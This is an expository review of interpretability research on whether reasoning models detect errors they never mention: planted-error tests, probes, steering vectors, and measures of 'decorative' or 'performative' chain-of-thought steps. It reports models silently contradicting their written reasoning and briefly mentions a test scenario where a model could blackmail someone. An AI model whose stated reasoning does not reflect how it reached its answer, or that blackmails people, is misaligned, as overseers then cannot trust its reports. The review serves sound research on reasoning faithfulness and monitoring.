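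## Do models register errors that they never mention?

A model's activations often contain signs of an error that its text never mentions, but there is much less evidence that the model acts on these signs. If a chain of thought includes "3 + 4 = 6" and continues without mentioning the error, a researcher may still be able to distinguish the activations from those after "3 + 4 = 7". That alone would not show that the difference helps the model reach the right answer, or that the model is reporting it when it writes a sentence such as "let me verify".

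### Right answers after a wrong chain of thought

Reasoning models write a chain of thought and then a response to the user, and the two can disagree. In *Decoding the Critique Mechanism in Large Reasoning Models*, Phan, Nguyen and colleagues looked for such cases. For each question, GPT-5 wrote the opening of a chain of thought, made an arithmetic mistake at the earliest plausible point, and stopped there. The researchers put this text at the start of the tested model's reasoning and let it continue. They tested Qwen3-4B and the R1-Distill models with 8, 14 and 32 billion parameters on GSM8K and on MATH500, a harder set of 500 problems.

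In one problem, Janet's ducks lay 16 eggs a day. She eats three, bakes with four and sells the rest for $2 each, so she makes $18. The planted text adds 3 and 4 to get 6. The largest model continued from this error, calculated that 10 eggs were left, and ended its chain of thought with $20. In its response, it wrote that 3 + 4 = 7, that 9 eggs were left, and that Janet makes $18. It never mentioned that it had reached a different answer in its chain of thought.

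The R1-Distill models recovered silently in 55% to 78% of GSM8K cases and 41% to 59% of MATH500 cases. They corrected the error within the chain of thought in under 6% of GSM8K cases. Qwen3-4B made such corrections far more often, in 43% of GSM8K cases and 82% of MATH500 cases. It recovered silently in 20% of GSM8K cases and 11% of MATH500 cases, although another table in the paper lists the MATH500 figure as 6%.

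Phan and colleagues conclude that the models can detect errors without mentioning them. They also consider two simpler explanations. The models may have memorised the answers to these public problems, or they may ignore the chain of thought and solve the problem again in the response.

### Did the models notice the error or start again?

The researchers ran several variants of the experiment to test these explanations. The table shows the rate of silent recovery on GSM8K-style problems.

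| Variant | Qwen3-4B | R1-Distill 8B | R1-Distill 14B | R1-Distill 32B |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Original experiment | 20% | 55% | 77% | 74% |
| Newly written problems | 49% | 69% | 71% | 72% |
| Question removed | 12% | 41% | 62% | 67% |
| Response starts "Based on my thinking above," | 12% | 32% | 55% | 63% |
| Reasoning stopped right after the error | 81% | 67% | 78% | 80% |

GPT-5 created the new problems by changing the numbers, names and settings of the GSM8K problems. The models can't have memorised the new answers, but they still recovered often, so memorised answers don't explain the result. The new problems kept the original solution steps, so the models may have learned the method, but that would only make it easier to solve the problem again.

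The evidence that the model isn't re-solving the problem is weak. Removing the question was meant to make the model rely on the faulty chain of thought, but in the paper's example, that chain still gives the 16 eggs, the three for breakfast, the four for muffins and the price. The model can redo the whole calculation from these numbers, and it does so in its response.

Starting the response with "Based on my thinking above," doesn't force the model to use its earlier reasoning. In the printed example, the model writes the phrase and then works out 3 + 4 = 7 from scratch. But the phrase lowered the recovery rate in every model, including a drop from 54% to 32% for the largest model on MATH500. If the phrase made the models rely more on the chain of thought, this drop suggests that many of the original recoveries came from disregarding it.

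The last row of the table is also consistent with the models re-solving the problem. When the researchers ended the reasoning right after the planted error, the R1-Distill models recovered at least as often as when the reasoning continued. Qwen3-4B reached the right answer in 63% of GSM8K cases when the reasoning continued, counting both kinds of recovery, and in 81% after the early stop. The models could evidently solve these problems while writing the response, and more reasoning from the error only added wrong text. On MATH500, however, Qwen3-4B recovered in just 8% of cases after the early stop, so it seems to need its chain of thought on harder problems.

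A model that solves the problem again in its response will recover from the error whether or not it registered it. These experiments therefore show that the final answer need not follow from the written reasoning, but they don't show that the model detected the error.

### The critique vector

Phan and colleagues also looked for a signal behind the recoveries in the models' activations. They compared pairs of runs on questions from GSM8K's training set. In one run the chain of thought was correct, and in the other it contained the planted error and reached a wrong conclusion. The response was right in both. For each run, they averaged the activations over the words of the response, and then took the average difference between the runs:

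*v* = average of (*h* after the faulty chain − *h* after the correct chain)

Here *h* is the average activation at one layer, and *v* is what the researchers call the critique vector. To steer a model, they added *v* multiplied by a number between −1 and 1. They also found that the vector makes words such as "wrongly", "Nope" and "Actually" more likely for Qwen3-4B, and "Wait", "however" and Chinese words for "but" more likely for the largest R1-Distill model.

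Steering changed how many errors the models caught. When asked to find the wrong step in a solution, the models were 1 to 7 percentage points more accurate with the full vector added, depending on the model and benchmark, and less accurate by a similar amount with it subtracted. The effect on recovery from planted errors was larger in some cases. In this experiment, which used different sampling settings, Qwen3-4B answered 77% of the altered GSM8K problems correctly without steering, nearly 90% with the vector added, and just above 50% with it subtracted. On problems with no planted error, the gains from steering were mostly small, and accuracy fell slightly in two of the sixteen comparisons.

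This is good evidence that activations along this direction can affect error detection, although Jia and Mu's steering mostly failed, so much depends on how researchers choose the direction. The evidence is weaker that the models rely on the direction when nobody steers them. A correct response contradicts the text before it only when the chain is faulty, so the vector may capture that contradiction or a general tendency to object, which would fit words like "Nope" and "but". A model that objects more would catch more errors but also raise more false alarms, and steering did sometimes make Qwen3-4B reject more correct solutions. The researchers compared their vector with one for the word "wrong", which had no consistent effect, but this is a less direct control than the random directions of equal size that Tsui used.

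They also tried to show that the signal reflects recovery and not just the presence of faulty text. A probe trained to tell the two kinds of run apart labelled nearly all new recoveries correctly. But it also labelled 64% to 68% of the runs where the model failed to recover as recoveries, so it was partly responding to the faulty chain. A second probe, trained only on runs with a planted error, separated recoveries from failures well. However, it used activations from the response, which already contained the right or wrong numbers, so it can't show that the model had registered the error before writing the correct sum.

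### What probes can show

Researchers train a probe, often a weighted sum of the model's activations, on many texts labelled right or wrong, then test it on new ones. The usual measure, AUROC, is the probability that the probe gives a randomly chosen wrong text a higher error score than a randomly chosen right one. It is 0.5 for guessing and 1 for perfect separation.

A high score means that the activations contain information that correlates with errors. That information could be about the error itself or about something that often accompanies errors, such as the difficulty of the problem. The score also doesn't show whether the model uses the information.

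Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2025) probed six reasoning models in *Reasoning Models Know When They're Right*. A long chain of thought often contains several answers before the final one, so they split each chain at phrases such as "wait" and "alternatively" and used the probes to predict whether each intermediate answer was right. The probes mostly scored above 0.7 on new problems of the kind they had been trained on. For R1-Distill-Llama-8B, a probe trained on competition mathematics scored 0.84 on similar problems and 0.83 on GSM8K, but only 0.63 on logic puzzles. Even a probe trained on the logic puzzles scored only 0.67 on them, so the probes do not detect a general marker of correctness.

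The probe could also predict whether an answer would be correct before the model had written it, though less well. Its accuracy peaked at 79% and was 14 points lower a tenth of the way into the passage leading up to the answer. Accuracy is a poor measure here because about 77% of this model's intermediate answers were right, so always predicting "right" would have been nearly as accurate as the probe at its peak.

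The researchers then used the probe to stop the model once an answer looked likely enough to be right. This cut the text by about 24% and left accuracy almost unchanged, at 88.2% instead of 88.6%. So the model had kept reasoning after its activations already indicated a right answer. Zhang and colleagues take this as a sign that reasoning models don't fully use the information they have about correctness. The experiment supports this interpretation for cases where models needlessly recheck right answers, but it didn't test whether they overlook signs that an answer is wrong.

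### High confidence in wrong solutions

*Hidden Error Awareness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, by Yuan, Su and colleagues, compares a probe with models' stated confidence as ways to detect the models' own errors. Qwen2.5-3B gave its wrong solutions an average confidence of 4.55 out of 5, almost as high as the 4.87 it gave its right ones. On 200 new mathematics problems, stated confidence scored 0.67, while a probe reading the activations at the end of each solution scored 0.95, one of the best results in the paper. The probe scored 0.85 for R1-Distill-Qwen-7B and 0.74 for Qwen2.5-7B. *Language Models Steer on Injected Uncertainty Tokens, but Fail to Self-Monitor* asks models to rate their confidence after each step and checks whether the rating drops at the first error. It concludes that models fail to monitor themselves as they reason.

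Yuan and colleagues argue that the models conceal what they know, partly because a probe scored 0.79 after only the first step of a solution, while a classifier that read the words of that step scored 0.59. But if the first step contains no mistake, the model has no mistake to conceal yet. More likely, the activations reflect how hard the problem is for the model. The word classifier was also very simple, and *Effectiveness of Hidden-State Probes for Localizing Reasoning Failures* (2026) found that a linear classifier understates how well features of the text predict a wrong answer, although adding a probe's score still improved the prediction.

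To control for difficulty, Yuan and colleagues had models solve the same problem several times and compared their right and wrong solutions. In the four models without reasoning training, the probe gave wrong solutions higher error scores on average, though the difference was very small in one of them. In the reasoning model, R1-Distill-Qwen-7B, wrong solutions scored lower, but the difference was not significant, with only 14 problems to compare. In that model, the probe may be detecting only how hard the problem is.

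The researchers tried four ways of using the signal to improve answers, and none worked well:

- **Steering:** removing the error direction from the activations raised accuracy by at most 4 percentage points, and the strongest setting cost Qwen2.5-3B 6 points.
- **Selection:** choosing the solution with the lowest error score out of 12 gave Qwen2.5-3B 62% accuracy, compared with 56% for a random choice and 75% for a majority vote.
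- **Revision:** asking for a second attempt only when the first was actually wrong added just 1 point.
- **Patching:** blending in activations from a right solution, in equal parts, reduced Qwen2.5-3B's accuracy from 65% to zero.

The selection result is the most revealing. A probe that scores 0.95 should be good at picking a right solution from a set that contains one, unless it mainly distinguishes hard problems from easy ones, in which case it would help little in choosing between solutions to the same problem.

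Yuan and colleagues found no reliable way to exploit the signal, but these failures don't establish their conclusion that it is "diagnostic, not causal", meaning that it indicates an error but plays no part in producing or fixing it. Activations taken from one text may not fit another, so patching could disrupt a model even if it normally uses the signal. In the patching test, removing the error direction also raised Qwen2.5-7B's accuracy from 33% to 47%, although this was measured on few problems.

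### Signals after a planted error

Planting errors lets researchers compare the same problem with and without a mistake, so the problem's difficulty can't explain any difference between the two cases. *The Knowing-Saying Gap* (Goel, Bandyopadhyay and Shenk, 2026) used this method on arithmetic problems of two to four steps. The researchers replaced the model's answer to one step with a wrong one, such as a result ten times too large, and had the model continue. They tested four small models with 3 to 8 billion parameters, one of them both with and without its reasoning mode.

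In every case, a probe detected the planted error with an AUROC of at least 0.98, but the models rarely expressed doubt in their text. Without a reasoning mode, none did so in any of its 258 continuations. With one, Qwen3-4B expressed doubt in only 1–2%. The same probe was no better than guessing at predicting whether the error would lead to a wrong final answer, with scores between 0.47 and 0.53. When the researchers had the model redo the wrong step, the probe flagged far fewer errors, but the number of right answers did not rise to match.

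The probe's scores are evidence that the models encoded information about the planted errors, but there was no sign that this information helped them recover. The evidence is also weaker than the scores suggest. Most of the separation between clean and altered texts had already appeared after the first of about 30 layers, which is very early for a model to have checked a calculation. The problems came from 12 templates with a fixed stock of numbers, so the probe may have learned which values looked unusual. However, it scored above 0.91 on kinds of error it had not been trained on, which makes it less likely that it relied only on superficial cues. Without the reasoning mode, the models solved only 23% to 31% of the unaltered problems, which left few cases where the planted error could make a difference.

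An informal experiment on R1-Distill-Qwen-7B found a direction in the activations that separated chains of thought with a changed number from unchanged ones. Pushing the activations along this direction made the model correct itself when there was no mistake, and pushing them the other way made it ignore mistakes. In ordinary reasoning, the direction was also strongly active at an error that the model never corrected. This suggests that the model can use such a signal and that the signal doesn't always show up in the text. But the experiment kept only pairs of chains in which the changed number made words like "Wait" much more likely, so the direction may partly represent starting a correction. It also didn't measure how often the signal appeared at errors or at correct steps.

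### A check that runs too early

In *The Validation Gap*, Bertolazzi, Mondorf and colleagues (2025) offer an explanation for how a model could have the right result available and still approve a wrong one. They gave four models with up to 3.8 billion parameters short solutions with single-digit sums and had them judge each solution valid or invalid. Some solutions contained a planted error in the sum, such as "5 + 8 = 16", and others in the closing statement, such as "5 + 8 = 13. Thus, Jane has 16 apples."

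The researchers traced the verdict to certain attention heads, units that carry information from one part of the text to another. These heads mainly check whether the result of the sum matches the number in the closing statement, not whether 5 + 8 really is 13. The check takes place in the middle layers, before the higher layers where the models mostly compute the sum.

When Bertolazzi and colleagues fed activations from the higher layers back into lower ones, the models detected many more errors. This is stronger evidence than a probe score that the models contain information they don't use, because supplying it to the check changed the result. The finding might also help explain why GPT-4 recovered least often in Yee and colleagues' experiment when the text repeated the same wrong number, because a check for matching numbers would miss the error. However, GPT-4 is much larger than the models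 Bertolazzi and colleagues tested, and nobody has shown that it checks sums this way.

### Switching off a written check

Lee, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *The Geometry of Self-Verification in a Task-Specific Reasoning Model*, studied a case where the written check does seem to reflect an internal one. They used reinforcement learning to train a 3-billion-parameter model on a number puzzle called CountDown, in which the model might have to combine 20, 14 and 40 to make 28. The model writes out successive attempts and marks each as "(this works)" or "(not 28)", so the researchers knew where every check took place.

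Of the model's 576 attention heads, 33 attended to the target number when the model reached a right solution. Turning off just three of them disabled the check, so the model nearly always failed to recognise a right solution and kept searching. Turning off three random heads had no such effect. In this case, the model has internal information about whether its solution is right and relies on it to write "this works".

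The same approach was less effective on R1-Distill-Qwen-14B, a general reasoning model. After the researchers turned off hundreds of attention heads, the model usually rejected the right solution at first. But it then often corrected itself, writing for example "Wait, 68 − 11 + 5 is 62 so that works." It must have had another way of checking, which the researchers did not find.

CountDown answers are also unusually easy to check. The target is in the prompt, so the model only has to compare two numbers, and Lee and colleagues point out that most reasoning problems offer no such reference. Turning off the heads made the model reject right answers, whereas a planted-error test measures whether a model accepts wrong ones. The researchers did show, in a few examples, that steering could make the model declare success without finding a solution.

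## Does a written check change the answer?

Some written checks change the model's answer and many apparently don't, but the usual ways of measuring this can miss a check's effect. Researchers test for an effect by altering the check itself instead of planting an error for it to catch. Von Recum and colleagues did this only roughly, because the paraphrases that removed doubt and lowered accuracy also changed much else. A more precise test alters one sentence at a time and records how much the model's answer changes.

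### Necessity and sufficiency

Take the problem about Mia's pens again. The model has calculated 3 × 4 = 12 and 12 + 6 = 18, and then writes "Check: 3 × 4 + 6 = 18." An experimenter can test that last line in two ways:

- **Necessity:** keep the calculation and alter the check, for example to "3 × 4 + 6 = 17". If the model still answers 18, it didn't need the check.
- **Sufficiency:** alter the calculation so that it leads to 20, and keep the check. If the model answers 18, the check was enough to bring it back.

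The sufficiency test is like a planted-error test, except that the experimenter supplies the correct check, so the result doesn't depend on whether the model would have written one.

Zhao, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *Can Aha Moments be Fake?*, combine the two tests in what they call the True-Thinking Score. They treat each sentence as a step, cut the chain of thought after it, and add the words "The final result is". They then read off the probability that the model assigns to its reference answer, the one it gives after the complete, unaltered chain. They do this under four conditions. Suppose the probabilities of answering 18 are as follows:

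| Earlier steps | Check | Probability of 18 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Intact | Intact | 0.98 |
| Intact | Altered | 0.97 |
| Altered | Intact | 0.60 |
| Altered | Altered | 0.10 |

The score is the average of the two differences that the check makes, ignoring their signs:

score = ½ (|0.98 − 0.97| + |0.60 − 0.10|) = ½ (0.01 + 0.50) = 0.255

A test of necessity alone would have given this check a score of 0.01, making it look useless. Because the score ignores signs, a check that pushes the model away from its reference answer scores as high as one that pushes it towards that answer. The reference answer can also be wrong, so the score measures how much a check influences the model, not whether that influence is good.

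Zhao and colleagues call a step "decorative" if it hardly affects the answer. The 2026 revision of their paper covers eleven open-weight models with between 1.5 billion and about a trillion parameters. On MATH, a set of competition problems, nearly 60% of the steps written by Qwen3.6-35B scored 0.005 or less. The share was about 35% for Kimi-K2.6, the largest model, and nearly 30% for Nemotron3-Super-120B. Larger models generally had fewer such steps. *Outcome Rewards Do Not Guarantee Verifiable or Causally Important Reasoning* (2026) reports that more training that rewards right answers does not necessarily have the same effect.

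These shares don't show what proportion of checks are idle, because they cover every kind of step and most of the low-scoring steps were intermediate calculations. But some checks did score low. In one solution, a model finds that the side of an octagon is 10√2 − 10, or about 4.14 inches. It then writes "Wait, but let me compute", works out the same expression to more decimal places, and gets 4.14 again. Every sentence of this check scored below 0.005. In other cases, the researchers altered the earlier numbers and left a correct check in place, and the model still gave a wrong answer.

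They then tried to make a model use the checks it had ignored. They subtracted the average activations at steps scoring zero from the average at steps scoring at least 0.9, and added the result to the model's activations at the check. When they did this at the best layer, the model gave the right answer in about 51% of the cases where it had answered incorrectly despite a correct check.

Part of that gain may come from any disturbance to the model. In a related test, the researchers steered models to disregard an altered step that had led them to a wrong answer. Random directions of the same size corrected between 21% and 77% of these answers, depending on the model and the problems, although the real direction always did better. The result was clearer in the opposite test, where the researchers steered models towards an altered step they had been disregarding. This made 14% to 60% of their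 right answers wrong, compared with 2% to 22% for random directions. So something in the activations affects whether a model uses a step it has written.

### What the score can miss

A low score doesn't always mean the model ignored the step. The score is calculated from differences, so it is also close to zero if the model gives the same answer under all four conditions, for instance because it can solve the problem from the question alone.

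One of the paper's examples is open to a similar objection. Nemotron3-Nano simplifies a trigonometric expression to cot *x* and then checks the result by repeating the algebra. Altering the check moved the model's confidence in cot *x* by less than a billionth, whether or not the earlier steps were intact. But Zhao and colleagues alter the earlier steps only by changing their numbers, and "cot *x*" contains no numbers. The model could presumably still copy the answer from the altered steps, regardless of the check.

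Changing numbers can also make a check look unnecessary when the model relies on it. The researchers change each number in a step by up to 3, or remove the step if it has no numbers. An altered check therefore contains a planted error, often an obvious one. A model might rely on "3 × 4 + 6 = 18" in ordinary use but disregard "3 × 4 + 6 = 17" because it is plainly false, so its answer would stay the same.

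Forcing an immediate answer can also hide the effect of a check. *Thought Anchors* (Bogdan, Macar and colleagues, 2025) demonstrates this with a question about how many binary digits the base-16 number 66666 has. R1-Distill-Qwen-14B was initially heading for 20, because each base-16 digit corresponds to four binary digits. The right answer is 19, because the first 6 is 110 in binary once the leading zero is dropped. Sentence 12 of the model's reasoning introduced a recheck, and sentence 13 began converting the number to decimal, which eventually led to 19.

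The researchers had the model continue 100 times from each point in the chain. The share of correct answers fell between sentences 6 and 12, then jumped at sentence 13. When they made the model answer immediately instead, the jump disappeared, because the model had only begun the conversion. A sentence like "let me do this another way" can affect the answer only through the sentences that follow it, and the True-Thinking Score leaves those out.

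Even when researchers let the model continue, not every check looks important. In 20 solutions to ten hard problems, Bogdan and colleagues found that sentences that made a plan or expressed doubt affected the final answer more than most other sentences did, while sentences that verified earlier work had less effect.

A check can also make a wrong answer more likely. In one solution, the model counts how many more 4s than 8s appear in the page numbers of a 488-page book. It counts 48 fours in the units place instead of 49, so it gets a difference of 89 instead of 90. Later it recounts the fours in the hundreds place "to be thorough." Writing the sentence that introduces this recount made the model 41 percentage points more likely to end by stating its wrong answer. The model was checking the wrong digit place, and the check seems to have reinforced the mistake.

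Scoring steps one at a time can also make redundant checks look unnecessary. If a model verifies 18 in two different ways, altering either check leaves the other intact, so each looks dispensable even though altering both might change the answer. *Measuring and curing reasoning rigidity* (2026) shows that if *k* steps can replace one another, the necessity of each is at most 1/*k*. It can even be zero, because one intact step may be enough. The sufficiency half of the True-Thinking Score reduces this problem by altering the earlier steps that could replace the check. But this leaves the model with one correct line after many altered ones, and a model that goes with the majority might still have used the check if there had been only one error.

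Deleting many steps at once partly avoids this problem. Zhao and colleagues removed the lowest-scoring half of the steps and gave Nemotron3-Super-120B the rest. Its accuracy on MATH stayed close to the original level, whereas removing the highest-scoring steps quickly lowered it. If the low-scoring steps had mostly been backups for one another, removing so many together should have lowered accuracy more.

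Still, the model wrote the surviving steps after the deleted ones, and perhaps because of them. A check might prompt a better calculation, and once that calculation is on the page, the check is no longer needed. A training experiment suggests that models can often do without such prompts. After fine-tuning on 300 shortened chains, Nemotron3-Nano-30B wrote a third less and still solved 88% of a sample of MATH problems. (The paper puts the reduction at 66%, but its own token counts fall from 732 to 488.)

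Experiments that delete a step and let the model continue have a different problem, because the model may write the same idea again a few lines later. In *Thought Branches*, Macar, Bogdan and colleagues (2025) therefore generate new continuations until the idea no longer reappears, and only then measure its effect.

They also question edits written by the experimenter. In a fictional scenario where a model could blackmail someone, handwritten sentences expressing doubt or ethical concern changed its decisions less than sentences of similar meaning that the model had generated at that point. Such edits would understate how much a model's own doubts can affect its decisions. In mathematics, however, the model carried on as if nothing had happened after 9% of handwritten insertions and 32% of its own sentences, while the average size of the effect was similar. It's therefore hard to say in which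 direction handwritten edits distort the results for mathematical checks.

### Steps written after the model has settled on an answer

A model's answer may be fixed long before the model stops writing. Boppana, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *Reasoning Theater*, trained probes to predict the final answers of DeepSeek-R1 and GPT-OSS-120B from their activations. On easy questions that mainly required recall, the probes could predict the answer far earlier than a monitor that read only the text. Any checking after that point might not affect the answer.

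In the same experiments, backtracking and "aha" moments occurred almost exclusively in responses where the probes showed a large shift in the model's expected answer. This suggests that models don't write "wait" purely out of habit, because if they did, it would probably appear in the other responses too. However, the comparison is between whole responses, so it doesn't establish that the doubt caused the shift.

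In *When Reasoning Traces Become Performative* (May 2026), Li, Yang and colleagues studied steps that come after the model has apparently settled on an answer. At the end of each step, they used the model's activations to estimate the probability it gave to the correct answer, and counted the model as committed if the estimate was above 30%. They then selected steps where the estimate disagreed with the text about whether the model had reached the answer, and where the estimate changed by less than 2 percentage points during the step.

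Li and colleagues examined 314 solutions containing 1,704 such steps, and the committed answer did not change during any step. In 90% of the steps, the estimate moved by less than a tenth of a percentage point. They argue that if the models had really been verifying their answers, at least a few would have revised them.

But the finding that no answer changed mostly reflects how they selected the steps. The sample included only steps where the check moved the estimate by less than 2 points. The estimate averaged 85%, so a check that made the model abandon its answer would have moved it by much more than 2 points and could not have been in the sample.

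It would be weak evidence even without that rule. The estimate tracks the correct answer, so the models counted as committed were mostly committed to the right one. A perfect checker and a model that only imitated checking would therefore both have made no revisions in these 314 solutions.

For the same reason, most checks in ordinary output can't settle the question. *First Try Matters* found that over 90% of reflections kept the existing answer, and that models reflected more on easier problems, where there is usually less to correct. The 90% figure includes reflections that left a wrong answer in place. According to *Superficial Reflection or Genuine Thought?* (2025), the checks that DeepSeek-R1 and QwQ write after reaching an answer mostly repeat their earlier reasoning. Repeating a calculation can expose an arithmetic error, but it will probably reproduce a misreading of the question.

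Many of the steps that Li and colleagues selected were not checks. Steps no longer qualify once the text has stated the correct answer, because the text then matches a high estimate. The sample would therefore exclude a line such as "let me verify: yes, 18", written after the answer 18. In one example that does qualify, R1-Distill-Qwen-14B calculates the average speeds of five runners and then names the fastest. The estimate for the right name was already 97% after the first step, but the next ten steps were an ordinary derivation.

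Two other experiments in the paper changed the text. In one, the researchers replaced a selected step with text from a different problem and kept the rest of the chain. Accuracy fell by only 0.2 percentage points, which could be chance, compared with about 2 points when they replaced a neighbouring or random step. So the selected steps mattered less than others, but no step mattered much when the model could still read the rest of the chain, including its conclusion.

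In the other experiment, the researchers cut the chain at a selected step and asked the model for an answer. Accuracy was 2.8 points higher than when they cut one or two steps away, and 7.8 points higher than when they cut at a random step. However, they had selected the step where the estimate for the correct answer was highest, which gave that cut an advantage. On MATH-500 and the science questions of GPQA-Diamond, which need more calculation, cutting at the selected step did no better than cutting at a neighbouring one.

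Adding a check, by contrast, often changed the answer. Li and colleagues added "Wait, let me verify each step..." to finished chains and let the models continue, using 40 problems from each benchmark. Qwen 3.5 9B improved from 27.5% to 77.5% on logical deduction, while Llama 3.1 8B fell from 87.5% to 65% on PrOntoQA, another logic test. Some of the gains may have come less from checking than from giving the model room to finish. Llama rose from 0% to 40% on GPQA-Diamond, but 0% on multiple-choice questions is worse than guessing, so many of its original chains had probably ended without a usable answer.

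### Editing the text or the activations

The True-Thinking Score relies on edits to the text. *Are Stated Reasoning Steps Causally Load-Bearing?* (Bhupatiraju and Nyaupane, September 2026) compared such edits with activation patching. Qwen3-4B received a list of facts about invented words, all of the form "the *r* of X is Y". It had to follow two to six of these facts in turn and write down the word it reached at each step.

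For every step, the researchers chose an alternative word and worked out which final answer it should lead to. They then introduced the alternative in two ways:

- **Text edit:** replace the word in the written step, delete everything after it, and let the model continue.
- **Activation patch:** leave the written word alone, but overwrite the model's activations at that word with those recorded when it had written the alternative.

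The answer changed to the predicted one after 88.2% of text edits and 76.9% of patches. Patches at random positions had this effect in about 11% of cases, so the model used most of its written steps. Where the researchers tried both methods on the same step, 111 answers changed only after the text edit and 14 only after the patch. The gap between the two methods was largest on the easiest problems, at 20 percentage points for two-step problems compared with 7 for six-step problems.

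A text edit can overstate how much the model relied on the original step. Suppose the model has already worked out the final word internally and writes the intermediate steps only because the instructions ask for them. If an edit changes a word in those steps, the model may continue from the new word and reach a different answer. This shows that the model will follow a new step, but not that it needed the old one. Patching reduces this problem because the visible text still gives the original word.

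But patching can also understate a step's influence. The main result comes from patching at layer 8 of 36, so anything the model reads from lower layers still reflects the original word. When the researchers also patched the underlying fact in the prompt, which the answer should depend on, the answer changed as predicted in only 83% of cases. Nearly half of the gap between the two methods might therefore come from the limits of patching.

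A smaller model, Qwen3-1.7B, seemed to rely less on its steps than the larger model did. Its answer changed as predicted after 68% of patches on two-step problems but only 30% on six-step problems, while the larger model's rate stayed between 75% and 79%. Text edits gave rates 9 to 19 percentage points higher for the smaller model, so using them alone would have overstated how much it relied on its steps.

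Bhupatiraju and Nyaupane recommend treating scores from text edits as upper bounds. That is reasonable for invented words, because the model has little reason to reject a substituted one. In arithmetic, a model can often recognize that an edited number is wrong and ignore it, as GPT-OSS-20B seems to have done in Kang and colleagues' experiment. Zhao and colleagues' count of decorative steps could therefore be too low if models follow edited steps they would otherwise not have needed, or too high if models notice the edits and work around them. The lookup experiment can't show which effect is larger for self-checks, because its solutions contain no self-checks.

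## Does training models to check their work make them catch more planted errors?

Models trained to judge or repair reasoning recover from more planted errors, in one case 96% instead of 12%. But the experiments with the largest gains did not measure how often the trained models flagged correct steps as wrong. Some of the improvement may therefore come from a tendency to flag more steps, whether or not they are wrong, rather than from better checking.

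### What a before-and-after comparison needs

If a model recovers from 40% of planted errors before training and 60% after, it may have become better at telling wrong steps from right ones, but other changes would also raise the score. Testing the model on correct openings as well helps to distinguish these explanations.

| What the model learned | After a wrong opening | After a correct opening |
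| --- | --- | --- |
| To tell wrong steps from right ones | Recovers more often | Objects no more often than before |
| To recheck everything | Recovers more often | Writes more checks, probably with more false alarms |
| To ignore the opening and start again | Recovers more often, mostly silently | Gains less from the correct steps |
| To solve problems better | Recovers more often | Gives more right answers, as it does with no opening |

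Both versions of the model should continue the same openings. If each continued its own text, a difference in recovery could come from how the two versions write.

The experimenter also has to count the checks, because a trained model could catch more planted errors simply by checking more often, even if each check were no better than before. In *First Try Matters*, researchers fine-tuned models on chains of thought with between one and six reflections, keeping the total amount of training text equal. Models trained on chains with six reflections were more accurate than those trained on chains with one, but they also wrote an average of 5,636 more tokens of reflection per response.

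### Rewarding correct verdicts

Chen, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Learning to Self-Verify Makes Language Models Better Reasoners*, trained three Qwen2.5 models to judge their own answers. Each model first solved mathematics problems, and a program marked each answer right or wrong. The model then judged a selection of these solutions and earned a reward for each correct verdict, but none for solving the problems. Half of the selected solutions were right, so a model that rejected every solution would have earned only half the possible reward. For comparison, the researchers also trained the same models the usual way, by rewarding right answers.

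For the planted-error test, they collected solutions by Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct to 1,545 problems. GPT-4.1 turned these into openings of varying length and inserted mistakes. The model trained on right answers recovered only slightly more often than the untrained model, while the one trained on verdicts recovered much more often than either. (The paper gives the rates only in a chart.)

A difference in math ability can't easily explain the gap between the two trained models, because both were about equally accurate on ordinary problems. The table shows averages over six benchmarks.

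| Model size | Accuracy, trained on answers | Accuracy, trained on verdicts | Tokens, trained on answers | Tokens, trained on verdicts |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1.5 billion | 20.2% | 21.7% | 1,604 | 1,227 |
| 3 billion | 28.5% | 29.5% | 3,273 | 1,936 |
| 7 billion | 38.9% | 38.4% | 4,458 | 1,152 |

The models trained on verdicts also wrote much less, so they probably did not recover by rechecking everything at length. Chen and colleagues suggest that these models start a check when they detect a likely error and skip unnecessary checks. This is plausible, but they counted tokens rather than checks. They also report no test with correct openings, so a model that ignored the opening and briefly solved the problem again would have scored just as well.

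Some separate evidence suggests that the verdicts improved. When the 1.5-billion-parameter model judged another model's solutions, its accuracy rose from 46% to 62% after training on verdicts and stayed at 46% after training on answers. For the largest model, however, the two kinds of training produced almost the same accuracy (69.5% and 68.8%). The researchers also had the smallest model vote among 32 of its own solutions, then added its verdicts to the vote. After training on verdicts, adding the verdicts raised accuracy by 1.2 to 3.4 percentage points on three benchmarks and left it unchanged on a fourth. A model that rejected every solution could not have improved the vote, so the trained model's verdicts contained some information, though the 3.4-point gain was one extra problem out of 30.

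### Training on corrupted reasoning

A more direct approach is to train on planted errors. *Learning Robust Reasoning through Guided Adversarial Self-Play* (Li, Tadiparthi and colleagues, 2026) trains one model in two roles. In the first, the model rewrites about a tenth of a correct chain of thought to include a mistake, and earns a reward if the mistake leads to a wrong answer. In the second, it continues from the altered passage and earns a reward for the right answer. As the model gets harder to mislead, it has to write more effective mistakes.

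This kind of training compares several attempts at the same problem and learns nothing if they all fail. If a single attempt succeeds with probability *p*, the chance of at least one success in *G* attempts is

1 − (1 − *p*)^*G*.

At a success rate of 0.1%, the chance of at least one success in the 64 attempts used here is only about 6%. The researchers therefore added examples of repairs. They showed the model the correct and altered passages together, had it write a short correction, and trained it to produce that correction when it saw only the altered passage.

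They then had GPT-5 plant errors in solutions to grade-school problems that the model reliably solved. The first three columns of figures show how often the models recovered. The last shows how often they corrected their own wrong answers after being told that the answers were wrong.

| Model | Before training | Trained without repair examples | Trained with repair examples | Own wrong answers corrected, before and after full training |
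| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B | 12.4% | 34.4% | 95.6% | 0.2% → 6.1% |
| DeepScaleR-1.5B | 14.3% | 36.7% | 98.6% | 0.2% → 8.2% |
| Qwen3-4B | 13.8% | 40.5% | 98.2% | 2.3% → 9.3% |
| Qwen3-8B | 14.7% | 44.4% | 98.7% | 4.2% → 10.7% |

The test closely resembled the training. In both, the altered passages had the same relative length, appeared at the same four positions, and kept the style of the original. In training, every opening the model had to continue ended in an altered passage, so it could have learned to treat whatever came last as wrong.

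Some results suggest that the models learned a broader skill. They trained on harder problems than those in the test, and on mistakes they had written themselves. Training on mistakes written by GPT-5 led to slightly lower scores, so familiarity with GPT-5's style doesn't explain the gains. The models also got better at naming and explaining the first wrong step in a finished solution, which they had not practised. On this task, the smallest model's score rose from 12% to 87% on problems it reliably solved, and from 5% to 44% on the full set.

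The models improved only slightly at correcting their own errors, which is evidence against their having learned a general skill. A lower rate is expected on these errors because they occurred on problems the models found hard, but the 96% recovery rate on planted errors clearly can't be used to estimate how often a model can correct itself.

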